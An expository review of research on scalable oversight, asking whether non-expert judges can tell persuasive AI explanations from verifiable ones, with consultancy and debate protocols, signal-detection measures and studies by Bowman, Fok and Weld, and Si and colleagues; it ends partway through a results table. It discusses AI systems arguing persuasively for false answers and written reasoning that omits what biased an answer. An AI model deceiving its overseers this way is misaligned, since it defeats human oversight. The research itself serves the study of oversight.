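# Whether lay overseers can tell persuasive AI explanations from demonstrated ones

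## What separates a persuasive explanation from a demonstrated one

In lay oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), a person without expertise in a subject, called the lay overseer or judge, has to accept or reject an AI system's claims about it. Such judges are needed more now that large language models, which generate text, write derivations, audits and programs for users who could not have produced them. A model usually gives an explanation with its claim, and the judge must decide how well the explanation supports the claim.

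Suppose an AI system is asked whether any open route connects the entrance of a large maze to its exit, and it answers yes. It might add a fluent account of its reasoning, saying that it worked inward from both ends, ruled out the dead ends on the left and found that the central corridors connect. That account may or may not describe real work, and a reader who wants to know whether the answer is right must either solve the maze or trust the system. If the system draws the route instead, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

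A persuasive explanation raises the judge's belief in a claim, whether or not the claim is true. A demonstrated claim has support that the judge can check, by steps that a false claim would probably fail. A route drawn through a maze to show that it has a way out meets both definitions, since it also convinces people. If the maze had no way out, any line from entrance to exit would cross a wall, and the judge could find the crossing by tracing the line. A false claim that the maze has a way out can still come with an explanation as fluent as one for a true claim.

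In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) count a check as evidence for a judge only if it has a known chance of exposing an error if there is one, however the AI answers. Their example is a conference organiser who wants to know whether a schedule has conflicts. Comparing randomly chosen entries with the booking records meets this requirement. Asking the AI to explain the schedule more clearly does not, though the reply may suggest what to check next.

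When an AI system is in use, a person reads its answer and acts on it or discards it. During development, engineers can use the same kind of verdict as a training signal, adjusting the model to produce more of what people approved. Zhang and colleagues point out that much of the research on scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system, concerns such training signals. Rewarding persuasive wrong answers in training has wider effects than accepting one in use, because the model carries the mistake into its answers to many other people.

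Researchers study judges under a few fixed protocols. In consultancy, a single AI argues for an answer and replies to the judge's questions, and the judge decides. Experimenters often assign the AI its answer and make that answer wrong half the time, so that a judge gains nothing by always agreeing. In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to argue for, which is closer to ordinary use. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers before one judge. A critique is a second AI's statement of what is wrong with an answer. Critiques are one kind of verification aid, a term for anything that makes a claim easier for the judge to check, including verified quotations and smaller sub-claims. Many experiments use a weaker language model in place of the human judge, and the arguments that mislead such a model are evidence about people only by analogy.

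### Demonstrability in human groups

The idea that a person who is right can sometimes show it to people who are wrong comes from social psychology. Patrick Laughlin developed it with John Adamopoulos in 1980 and with Alan Ellis in 1986, in studies of group problem solving. They placed tasks on a continuum from intellective to judgmental. Intellective tasks, such as a Sudoku, the Tower of Hanoi or an algebra problem, have a demonstrably correct answer within a verbal or mathematical system. Judgmental tasks are matters of evaluation, behaviour or taste that have no such answer, so the group can only aim at agreement.

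Demonstrability in this sense requires four conditions. The group must agree on a verbal or mathematical system. It must have enough information to solve the problem within that system. Members who cannot solve the problem must know enough to recognise a correct solution. The member who has the solution must have the ability, motivation and time to show it to the others. Laughlin and Ellis found that when these conditions hold, one correct member is enough for the group to adopt the correct answer, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins".

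In a group made up of an AI system and a lay overseer, the AI may well have the ability and time to demonstrate a correct answer, but its motivation is an open question, and the overseer by definition lacks some of the knowledge needed to recognize that the answer is correct. The listener's motives can interfere too. Niccum (2022), in *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively*, quotes the management researcher Nate Meikle on the team member who wants the right answer but wants to please the boss more.

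Another possible explanation for "truth wins" is that the member with the right answer is simply the most confident one, and the others defer to that confidence. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested this with printed arguments, which had no tone of voice and no phrases like "it's obvious". They gave 42 students in Paris three short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Each student answered and then read an argument from an earlier participant. Students switched answers in 18 of 40 cases when they were wrong and read an argument for the right answer, and in none of 35 cases when they were right and read an argument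 for the wrong one.

A later control in the same paper comes closest to separating persuasion from demonstration. Participants were given a puzzle in which Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. They were asked whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. Most people answer that the facts do not settle it, because they do not know whether Linda is married. The correct answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she is not, Paul is looking at her. When people read this argument alongside one for the usual wrong answer, 21 of the 50 who had first answered wrong changed their minds. For other participants, Trouche and colleagues changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person. The facts do not settle that question, so the same argument for "yes", word for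 word, was no longer valid. Of 26 people who had the right answer, one gave it up after reading the invalid argument.

This is good evidence that ordinary people can respond to the logic of an argument and not just its surface, but its base is narrow. The puzzles are only a few lines long, everyone has all the facts, and the bad arguments came from people who believed them, not from a system optimised to convince. Even the valid argument failed to change the minds of more than half the readers who had started with a wrong answer. Confidence also influences people in other tasks. In a 1997 experiment reviewed by Trouche and colleagues, pairs solved easy mathematical problems. In twelve pairs the more confident member was wrong, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, add that few studies have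 observed groups directly, so it remains unclear to what extent, if at all, correct members demonstrate their solutions.

### Explanations that let the judge verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) applies demonstrability to AI advice, using the maze as an example. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets them check whether the AI's answer is correct. They concede that this may seem self-evident, but object that most work on explainable AI has instead aimed to show how the model reasons. Their tally of earlier experiments fits their thesis.

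Fok and Weld judge explanations by complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. If the AI gives an answer about a maze without drawing a path, the person can only trust it blindly or ignore it, and so ends up as accurate as the AI or as accurate as before. With a path, the person can check each answer, accept the correct ones and work out only the rest. Even an inaccurate AI can help in this way. Fok and Weld imagine an image-labelling task on which a person working alone is right 80% of the time and the AI only 10%, but the AI's explanations let the person tell perfectly when it is right. The person takes the AI's answer in that tenth of cases and works out the others, for an expected accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. If the explanations instead persuaded the person every time, accuracy would fall to 0.10.

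They compare the drawn path to a certificate in the theory of computation. For the problems that computer scientists call NP-complete, every known method of finding a solution may take a time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, while checking a proposed solution is quick. Take a network of points with lines between them, and ask whether three colours are enough to colour the points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The search may run through an enormous number of colourings. Someone who already has a finished colouring, the certificate, need only look at each line once. Tracing a path through a maze likewise takes time in proportion to its length, however long the search for it took. (A computer solves mazes easily, so the likeness lies in the gap between finding and checking as a person experiences it.)

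A legal path proves that there is a way out, but an illegal path doesn't prove that there is none, because another path may be legal. An AI that answers "no way out" would need a different certificate, such as an unbroken wall that separates the entrance from the exit.

Verifiability is also a matter of degree. Fok and Weld think a path that covers 90% of the way through a maze would probably still help, because it leaves the judge little to work out. They then consider a maze with three exits, where the AI names the exit with the shortest route from the start. A drawn path to that exit barely helps the judge, because it doesn't show how long the routes to the other two are. They conjecture that showing the shortest path to all three exits would restore the benefit. That seems right only if the judge can also see that the drawing doesn't omit a shorter route, which is easy in a maze with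 a single route to each exit and hard in one with many loops. Answers that depend partly on chance are the least verifiable. Whether a defendant will reoffend, for example, depends on events that nobody can observe at the time of the decision, so no explanation available then can verify the prediction.

### Plausible, faithful, verifiable

People want explanations to be plausible, faithful and verifiable, and they often treat these properties as one. A plausible explanation sounds right to its reader. A faithful one accurately represents how the model reached its answer. A verifiable one lets the reader determine whether the answer is correct. An explanation can have any one of these properties without the others.

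Suppose the system with the maze answered yes because the maze looked like others that had a way out, and then ran a separate search to produce a line for the user. The line would be a false account of how the system reached its answer, but the user could still see from it that the maze has a way out. Fok and Weld draw a parallel with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work: people often reach an answer by fast intuition and construct a justification afterwards, which a listener can use if it holds up. This matters for language models because, according to earlier work cited by Zhang and colleagues, a model's written reasoning can leave out factors that biased its answer. They call the resulting aim "verifiability without transparency", meaning that the user relies on checks to decide, with no access to the model's internals.

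An explanation can also describe an AI's decision procedure accurately without showing that the decision was right. A large linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a printout of the weights describes its procedure exactly, but nobody can tell from thousands of numbers whether a given decision was right. Fok and Weld give a subtler example, in which an AI classifies a film review as favourable and highlights the sentence about the special effects that "wowed" the reviewer. The highlight sounds reasonable and may mark exactly the words that drove the classification, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. In contrast, if the question is where Albert Einstein was born and the AI highlights the words in a trusted reference work that name Ulm, a judge can confirm the answer from the highlight. Both explanations consist of highlighted text, so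 a judge cannot tell from the format alone whether an explanation demonstrates that the answer is right or is only persuasive.

A faithful explanation has some value for a judge because it is evidence about the AI's reliability. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and its explanation highlights a smudge outside the lung, the physician has reason to trust the AI less. But the diagnosis may still be right for the wrong reason, so she must read the scan from scratch to find out whether the patient has cancer. A verifiable explanation would have given her evidence about the diagnosis itself.

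### The novice and the two experts

Few of the claims that reach a lay overseer come with a demonstration the overseer can check. Without one, the overseer must rely on testimony, believing the claim, if at all, because of who or what made it. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) gives the standard statement of this philosophical problem. A novice hears two supposed experts contradict each other on a question in their field. He has no opinions in that field that he trusts enough to use, and no time to become an expert. The problem is whether he can still have good reason to believe one more than the other.

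Much of what the experts say will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell for himself whether it is true, and some will be exoteric, meaning that he can. If he can see that an expert's premises are true and support her conclusion, he has what Goldman calls direct justification, which corresponds to demonstration. Usually he cannot, and he must rely on indirect justification, in which he infers from the way she argues that she has expertise, and from her expertise that her conclusion is probably true. For example, if one expert answers every piece of evidence the other offers, while the other never manages a rebuttal, the novice may take this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first expert knows more, even though he cannot judge the rebuttals themselves.

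Goldman is wary of more superficial signs of knowledge. Quick and smooth replies may show that a speaker has thought the matter through, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's observation that demeanour is an especially poor guide wherever there is a lucrative market for it. Fluency takes a language model almost no effort, so a judge has even less reason to read it as a sign of knowledge.

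A novice can also look beyond the arguments, to agreement among other experts, to credentials and other appraisals of the two, to their interests, and to their past records. Agreement counts for less than people suppose. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe a hypothesis H. Goldman shows with Bayes's rule, which governs how evidence should change a degree of belief, that Y's agreement adds support only if

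P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) > P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

A disciple who believes whatever his guru believes will agree with him with probability one, whether the guru is right or wrong, so his agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of a follower who agrees only 80% of the time, if he agrees as often when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. Two copies of one AI model come close to this case, because whatever misled one copy has probably misled the other.

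Interests are easier to discover, and they can matter a good deal. Goldman reports a 1999 study of publications on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. But checking interests helps only when it gives a novice reason to trust one expert over another. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a novice should do when all of the experts may have biases or interests at odds with his own, or when he cannot tell which of them do. AI debate has this difficulty by design, because the two systems argue for opposing answers and the judge knows that at least one of them is defending a falsehood, but not which.

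Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can check an expert's past answers and still need the expert, he argues, because whether a statement is esoteric depends on the position of the person judging it. In 2000, hardly anyone could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will be able to tell. A novice who has seen a forecaster proved right in this way many times has grounds to trust her next forecast, even if he understands none of her calculations.

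The later paper *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* divides the novice's options into assessing the issue itself and assessing the people who testify about it. It describes assessing the issue as extremely unpromising, because the experts are assumed to have much more training. That is fair for most disputes between experts. Certificates are the exception, because a person who could never have found the three-colouring can still check it.

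Whether an explanation is a demonstration depends on who receives it. Even the maze path demonstrates a solution only to a judge who knows what counts as a legal route, and Fok and Weld note that an explanation of a prostate scan requires a judge who knows where the prostate lies and how dark areas relate to tumours. The highlighted sentence about Einstein verifies the AI's answer for a reader who trusts the reference work. He no longer has to rely on the AI, but he still relies on the reference work's testimony. A mathematical proof demonstrates its theorem to a mathematician who can follow each line, but a reader who gets lost at the third line has to take the rest on trust. Extra technical steps, added for rigour, give him more to take on trust.

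## How experiments tell discernment from deference

When a judge accepts a true claim, experimenters cannot tell from her verdict whether she checked the support for it or trusted the AI. The difference shows only when the AI is wrong, because a judge with discernment will reject a larger share of the false claims than of the true ones. An experiment therefore has to include false claims, and the experimenters must know which claims are false while the judges do not.

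### How the experimenters know the answer

Some experimenters hide a text from the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test built on long texts. The AI systems had the story, while the judges had only the question, two possible answers and the arguments. Earlier readers with the whole story and unlimited time had all chosen the same answer, so the right answer was not in doubt. But the judges were laypeople only because the story was hidden from them, and they could have answered most of the questions themselves if they had read it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their AI systems were stronger than the judges only in having more information, and that future systems may also reason better. The experiment also relied on a tool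 that marked which quotations matched the text. Without it, an AI defending a wrong answer could have made up a different story, and the judge could not have found out.

Other experiments use subjects that the judges have never studied. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language that hardly anyone speaks. Experts checked which answers were right and helped to adapt many of the questions from professional materials, so that judges could not find the answers by searching for the exact wording. The judges' ignorance is real in this design, but the method works only for questions that human experts can already settle. The judges also choose between two options, one of which is certainly right, whereas overseers outside the laboratory can seldom be sure that any of their options is right.

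Experiments that use puzzles with known solutions need neither a hidden text nor an expert. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used detective stories in which the writer had fixed the culprit. Such puzzles show how people weigh arguments when specialist knowledge plays little part, which limits them as a model of lay oversight. Puzzle writers also make sure that the clues point to one solution, but nobody has done this for a patient's symptoms or for a large program that may contain a security flaw.

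### Why raw accuracy misleads

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 75 right. Judge A accepts every answer. Judge B accepts 60 of the 75 right answers and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones, so she is correct on 75 answers. Both judges score 75%, although only B shows any discernment.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 75 of 75 (100%) | 60 of 75 (80%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 25 of 25 (100%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
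| Accuracy if the AI is right 75% of the time | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | 50% | 70% |

The last row assumes that the judges keep the same habits when the AI gets worse. Let *p* be the share of the AI's answers that are right, *H* the hit rate (the share of right answers that the judge accepts) and *F* the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers that she accepts). Then

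accuracy = *pH* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*).

A accepts everything, so A's accuracy score is *p*. B's is 0.6 + 0.2*p*, which is higher than *p* only when the AI is right less than 75% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, A would score 95% and B 79%. Accuracy scores increasingly favour the judge who has stopped checking as the AI gets better.

A careful study reports separately how judges treat right answers and wrong ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, with the help of an AI's predictions. They got 72.5% of the questions right when a language model's explanation came with the prediction, and 48.5% with the prediction alone. With the explanation, they agreed with 89.2% of the correct predictions and corrected 47.5% of the incorrect ones, compared with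 62.5% and 27.5% without it. The explanations improved discernment, but people still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

A user may also want to know how often the answers she accepts are right, which is one of the measures in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). Judge B accepts 70 answers, of which 60 (86%) are right, and the figure for judge A is 75%. If the AI were wrong half the time, these figures would fall to 67% and 50%, even though neither judge had changed. The measure depends on both the judge and the AI, so a result obtained with one AI does not carry over to another.

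### Sensitivity and the threshold for acceptance

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, offers a measure of discernment that does not depend on how often the AI is right. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who have to detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. In the standard model, every claim leaves the judge with a stronger or weaker impression that it is true. True claims leave stronger impressions on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the judge accepts whatever exceeds some threshold. Her sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages:

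*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false acceptance rate).

The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0. For judge B, *z*(0.8) is 0.84 and *z*(0.4) is −0.25, so *d′* is about 1.1. A judge who accepts false claims as often as true ones has a *d′* of zero.

Judges with the same sensitivity can accept very different numbers of false claims. A lenient judge who accepts 95% of true claims and 71% of false ones has the same *d′* as B, and so does a strict judge who accepts only 43% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If a single false acceptance could do serious harm, the strict judge is the better overseer, although she is no better at telling true claims from false ones. Studies should therefore report the false acceptance rate alongside *d′*.

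The formula breaks down for judge A, because *z*(1) is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count of acceptances and 1 to each total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses this correction. With 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones, A's corrected rates are 75.5/76 and 25.5/26, which give her a *d′* of about 0.4 although she has no discernment. With 50 answers of each kind, the corrected rates would be equal and her *d′* would be zero. The correction can therefore make deference look like slight discernment in small samples with few wrong answers.

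Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used signal detection to interpret ten datasets on people who received AI advice, some of them doctors. The tasks ranged from diagnosing skin lesions to spotting deepfakes, and the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI correctly disagreed with a person's first judgment, people adopted its answer in only 34% of cases. When their first judgment was right and the AI's answer was wrong, they gave in to the AI in 20% of cases. Those rates give a *d′* of about 0.4. Berger and colleagues conclude that people discriminated poorly between good and bad advice and also relied on advice too little. People can therefore lack discernment without being deferential, and an experiment that reported only how often they accepted wrong advice would have made them look like good judges.

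### Confidence and changes of mind

In many experiments, judges give a probability as well as a verdict. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the claims she rates as 80% likely are true. Calibration is useful to anyone deciding which of her verdicts to act on, but it does not require discernment. A judge who knows that the AI is right 75% of the time can give every answer a probability of 75% and be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

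The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, does better. A true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0, and lower scores are better. The judge who always answers 75% scores 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75², or about 0.19. Judge B could give a probability of 86% to the answers she accepts and 50% to those she rejects, since 15 of her 30 rejected answers are right. She too would then be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.16. Her discernment improves her score only slightly, and more deference can still go with a better score. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, the group that deferred more to an AI that was right 75% of the time had the better Brier scores.

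Another approach is to ask people for their answer before and after they hear from the AI. A rise in accuracy shows that the AI helped, but copying alone can produce it. Someone who gets 55% right unaided and then adopts every answer of an AI that is right 75% of the time gains 20 percentage points without judging anything. Comparing how far people move towards the AI's answer when it is right and when it is wrong, as Recchia and colleagues do, is more informative. Equal movement suggests deference, while greater movement towards right answers suggests discernment. Recchia and colleagues also compare how well the person and the AI do as a pair with how well the AI does alone. Copying can at best match the AI, so a pair that beats it must be drawing on something else, though this may be the person's own knowledge rather than skill at judging explanations.

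### Measuring the reward for truth

When human verdicts serve as a training signal, it also matters what the AI gains by arguing for the truth. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a measure of this called the agent score difference. The experimenter runs each question twice. In one run the AI argues for the true answer, and *p*(true) is the probability that the judge then gives to that answer. In the other run it argues for the false answer, and *p*(false) is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer. The measure is

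agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

If a judge believes an honest AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of the two probabilities is about 0.29. The probabilities need not add up to one, because they come from different conversations. They do add up to one in a debate between two copies of one AI that speak simultaneously, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy the experimenter scores. The difference then amounts to a score of the judge's accuracy.

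Their argument against judge accuracy rests on an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses its answer freely and the judge always believes it. Current models are mostly truthful on the questions researchers use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, chose to argue for the right answer over 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems. OpenTrust would therefore be more accurate than any protocol in which a weak judge evaluates the answers, although it involves no oversight. Its agent score difference is zero, because the AI gains as much from a lie as from the truth. Judge A also scores zero. If B's acceptance rates stand in for probabilities, she scores log 0.8 − log 0.4, or 0.69.

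Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with a small language model, GPT-4o mini, as the judge. They used a version based on squared errors, in which 2 is a perfect score and 0 means that the judge rewards lies as much as truth. The judge scored 1.24 working alone and 1.23 after reading one argument without asking questions. In consultancy, where the judge could question the AI, the scores fell to between 0.28 and 0.37, while debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42. They infer that the exchange with the AI in consultancy itself made the judge easier to manipulate. The demonstration was small and did not test whether people are misled in the same way.

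The measure relies on models instructed to lie, which may lie less skilfully than a model that deceives in pursuit of its own goals. It is also an average, so a protocol could score well and still let through an occasional disastrous lie. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that later work should also examine the worst cases.

### Assigned answers, chosen answers and swapped sides

When the experimenter assigns the AI a wrong answer half the time, judges rule on as many false claims as true ones. The experimenter can also have the AI argue for each answer to the same question, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. Khan and colleagues ran their consultancies this way. When the AI chooses its own answers, its errors tend to fall on the harder questions, where judges need the most help. Judges may then reject few wrong answers partly because the questions are hard and partly because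 they trust the AI.

But few people would consult an assistant that was wrong half the time, and judges who expect such an assistant may be warier than ordinary users. A model may also argue badly for an answer it would not have given, particularly after training that rewarded truthful answers. Consultancy with assigned answers is also a weak baseline. If debate gives better results, this may only mean that hearing both sides is better than hearing the wrong side alone half the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues take this objection from earlier work.

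Open consultancy, where the AI chooses which answer to defend, avoids these problems but produces few false claims. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, each of the 192 participants judged four questions, and the AI's initial answer was wrong on exactly one of them, so only a quarter of the verdicts could show how people respond to an AI that is wrong. The results also depend on how honest current models are. An AI trained to pick the answer it could defend most persuasively would be a harder test, but the usual versions of open consultancy do not include that training. Open consultancy therefore measures how well people do with a particular AI, while assigning the answers measures whether people can tell true claims from false ones.

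A similar difficulty arises when researchers test a style of argument. Suppose that judges of a debate pick the true side 70% of the time, but 80% when the true side uses more technical language and 60% when the false side does. The language has then only pulled judges towards whichever side used it, and researchers who tested it on the true side alone would have mistaken a persuasive device for a verification aid. Liu and colleagues therefore apply each of their rhetorical manipulations to the true side in some debates and to the false side in others. A real aid would help the true side more than the false side, as verified quotations should, since fewer genuine quotations support a false answer.

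### People with an unreliable assistant

These distinctions affect how to interpret an influential early experiment reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022). Its design follows sandwiching, a method Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which the AI is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the AI without expert help, and experts mark the results only at the end. Bowman and colleagues simplified the method by using multiple-choice questions with known answers instead of experts.

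The participants could chat freely with a language model that made frequent mistakes. One group answered questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions at school, university and professional level. The other answered QuALITY questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the whole story. Each question had four options. The percentages of correct answers were as follows.

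| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model beat both the model alone and unaided people by a wide margin on both tasks. Participants described methods that sound like verification. On QuALITY, they asked the model for a quotation containing the answer and then looked for it in the story. On MMLU, they asked the model about each option as a separate true-or-false question, cleared the conversation each time, and watched for inconsistencies.

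The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and results from four people on each task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group who had done far better unaided than the others and the model, because the design calls for people who know less than the AI. They also showed participants the right answer after every question, which real overseers never get, although accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% from the first half of the assisted work to the second. Using the model also made people more confident. On MMLU, their confidence rose from 54% to 80% and their calibration got worse. The combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 MMLU questions and was right on 81% of them. Some participants accepted false claims because they sounded confident and plausible.

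The table does not separate cases where the model was right from cases where it was wrong, so it does not show where the gain came from. Recchia and colleagues obtained the data and looked at conversation length. On MMLU, conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 turns, and those that ended in a wrong one averaged 5.6. In a replication by the original team, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. People were also less likely to be right if they had taken more than one turn. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not.

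A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. Suppose people either know an answer or guess among the four options. To score 57.2% alone on MMLU, they must know about 43% of the answers. If they defer to the model on the other 57%, and it is right on 57.2% of those, they score about 76%, close to the observed 75.4%. The match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that the model does as well on questions people cannot answer as on the rest, and people may also have got better answers from the model than the plain prompt did. But the calculation shows that people could gain this much without any ability to judge the model's explanations.

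The correlation between long conversations and wrong answers does not show that questioning was useless, because hard questions lead to both, even when people cross-examine the model carefully. On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no such correlation, and conversations averaged 4.5 turns whether the answer was right or wrong. The same rough calculation gives 72% for that task, below the observed 76.8%. The difference is consistent with some people checking quotations against the story, though it could also come from better prompting. Participants had a text to check the model's claims against on QuALITY, but only their own knowledge on MMLU.

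If people gained on MMLU mainly by supplying answers the model lacked, the gain will shrink as models improve. Once a model knows everything its users know, someone who answers the familiar questions herself and defers on the rest will score the same as the model. For their own first study, Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions that people knew little about beforehand. On these questions, people with the AI did slightly worse than the AI alone.

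## How people judge an explanation from a single AI

A judge who consults a single AI usually makes a first guess, hears the AI's answer, reads its explanation and then revises her belief. Suppose she has to judge the claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. She may vaguely remember the Voyager probes. The AI answers that the claim is true, because Voyager 2 flew past in 1989 and Neptune has 14 known moons. She can compare this answer with what she remembers and ask whether the stated facts, if true, support it. With a trusted source and enough time, she can also look the facts up. If she adopts the answer without doing any of this, she is deferring.

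Several biases push judges towards deference at different moments. Anchoring can distort the first guess, because a judge who sees the AI's answer before forming her own view tends to stay too close to it. Fok and Weld cite several experiments in which explanations shown this early had that effect, which is a good reason to collect a first guess before the AI answers. Automation bias, which sets in when the answer arrives, is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to anything that contradicts it.

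Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that agrees with one's existing beliefs, affects how the judge reads the explanation and whatever she looks up afterwards. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people read an AI's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The research made them more confident in the answer even when it was wrong, and even when they could earn $15 for each question they got right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the explanation. For example, a wrong answer about Neptune could include the right date for Voyager 2's visit, and a judge who looked up the date would confirm that detail without testing the answer.

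A person who defers to an AI is not always making a mistake. Researchers often say that people rely on an AI appropriately if they accept its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Fok and Weld object that this definition depends on luck. Suppose an AI predicts repayment for two identical loan applications, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the definition, the lender should have trusted the AI about one and not the other, although nothing distinguished them. Fok and Weld propose judging reliance by whether the person or the AI could be expected to do better. By this standard, someone who is right 60% of the time should follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasion when it turns out to be wrong. This suits a user who wants good answers, but it is of little help to an overseer whose job is to find the AI's errors, because someone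 who always follows the AI finds none.

### Explanations that people could and could not check

In 2023, Fok and Weld tabulated earlier experiments on people who made decisions with AI advice and explanations. They judged that in 24 of the table's 29 entries, the explanation did not let people check the answer. The tasks in these entries included predicting whether defendants would reoffend, pricing apartments, spotting fake reviews and treating sepsis, and most of the explanations showed which factors had weighed most in the AI's decision. In 21 of the 24 entries, the person and the AI together did no better than whichever of the two did better alone. In the other three, the pair did better, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

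The person and the AI together did better than either alone in all five entries where the explanation allowed checking. These covered trivia, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes with a highlighted path, and two sets of multiple-choice questions that people could discuss with a language model.

Explanations that people could check helped in all five cases, while those they could not check helped in none, or at most three, of 24. The contrast is striking, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment would be, because Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves, knowing the results, and the tasks differed in much more than whether people could check the answer. In one of the five successes, the study by Bowman and colleagues, people's own knowledge may account for much of the gain. It is also unclear where to draw the line between the two groups. Fok and Weld classed written arguments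 about logical-reasoning questions as uncheckable, yet in the 2026 experiment with law-school entrance questions, a language model's explanations helped people correct more of the AI's errors. Such questions contain most of what a reader needs to test an argument about them, even if testing it takes effort and often fails.

The table helps explain why so many researchers had thought explanations useful. In many earlier experiments, the AI was much better than the people, and explanations improved people's decisions but never made them more accurate than the AI, which is also what would have happened if people had trusted the AI blindly.

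### Fast answers and wrong ones

How easily a judge can check a claim can also depend on the information she is given. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, varied that information while keeping the task the same. They asked 80 crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, to judge 20 claims each, half of them false. The claims, including the one about Neptune, came from a collection whose writers had used Wikipedia to write statements that would fool other people. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, received ten Wikipedia paragraphs for each claim and wrote a short paragraph explaining whether the claim was true. It was right 78% of the time.

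People who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time. Those who also read ChatGPT's explanation scored 74%, and those who read the Wikipedia paragraphs instead scored 73%. The explanation took about one minute per claim and the paragraphs about two and a half, so on average the explanation was the better tool. Si and colleagues then separated the claims ChatGPT had judged correctly from those it had got wrong. The percentages of correct verdicts were as follows.

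| What people saw with the claim | ChatGPT's explanation right | ChatGPT's explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 | 49 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79 | 54 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87 | 35 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both answers | 73 | 56 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87 | 43 |

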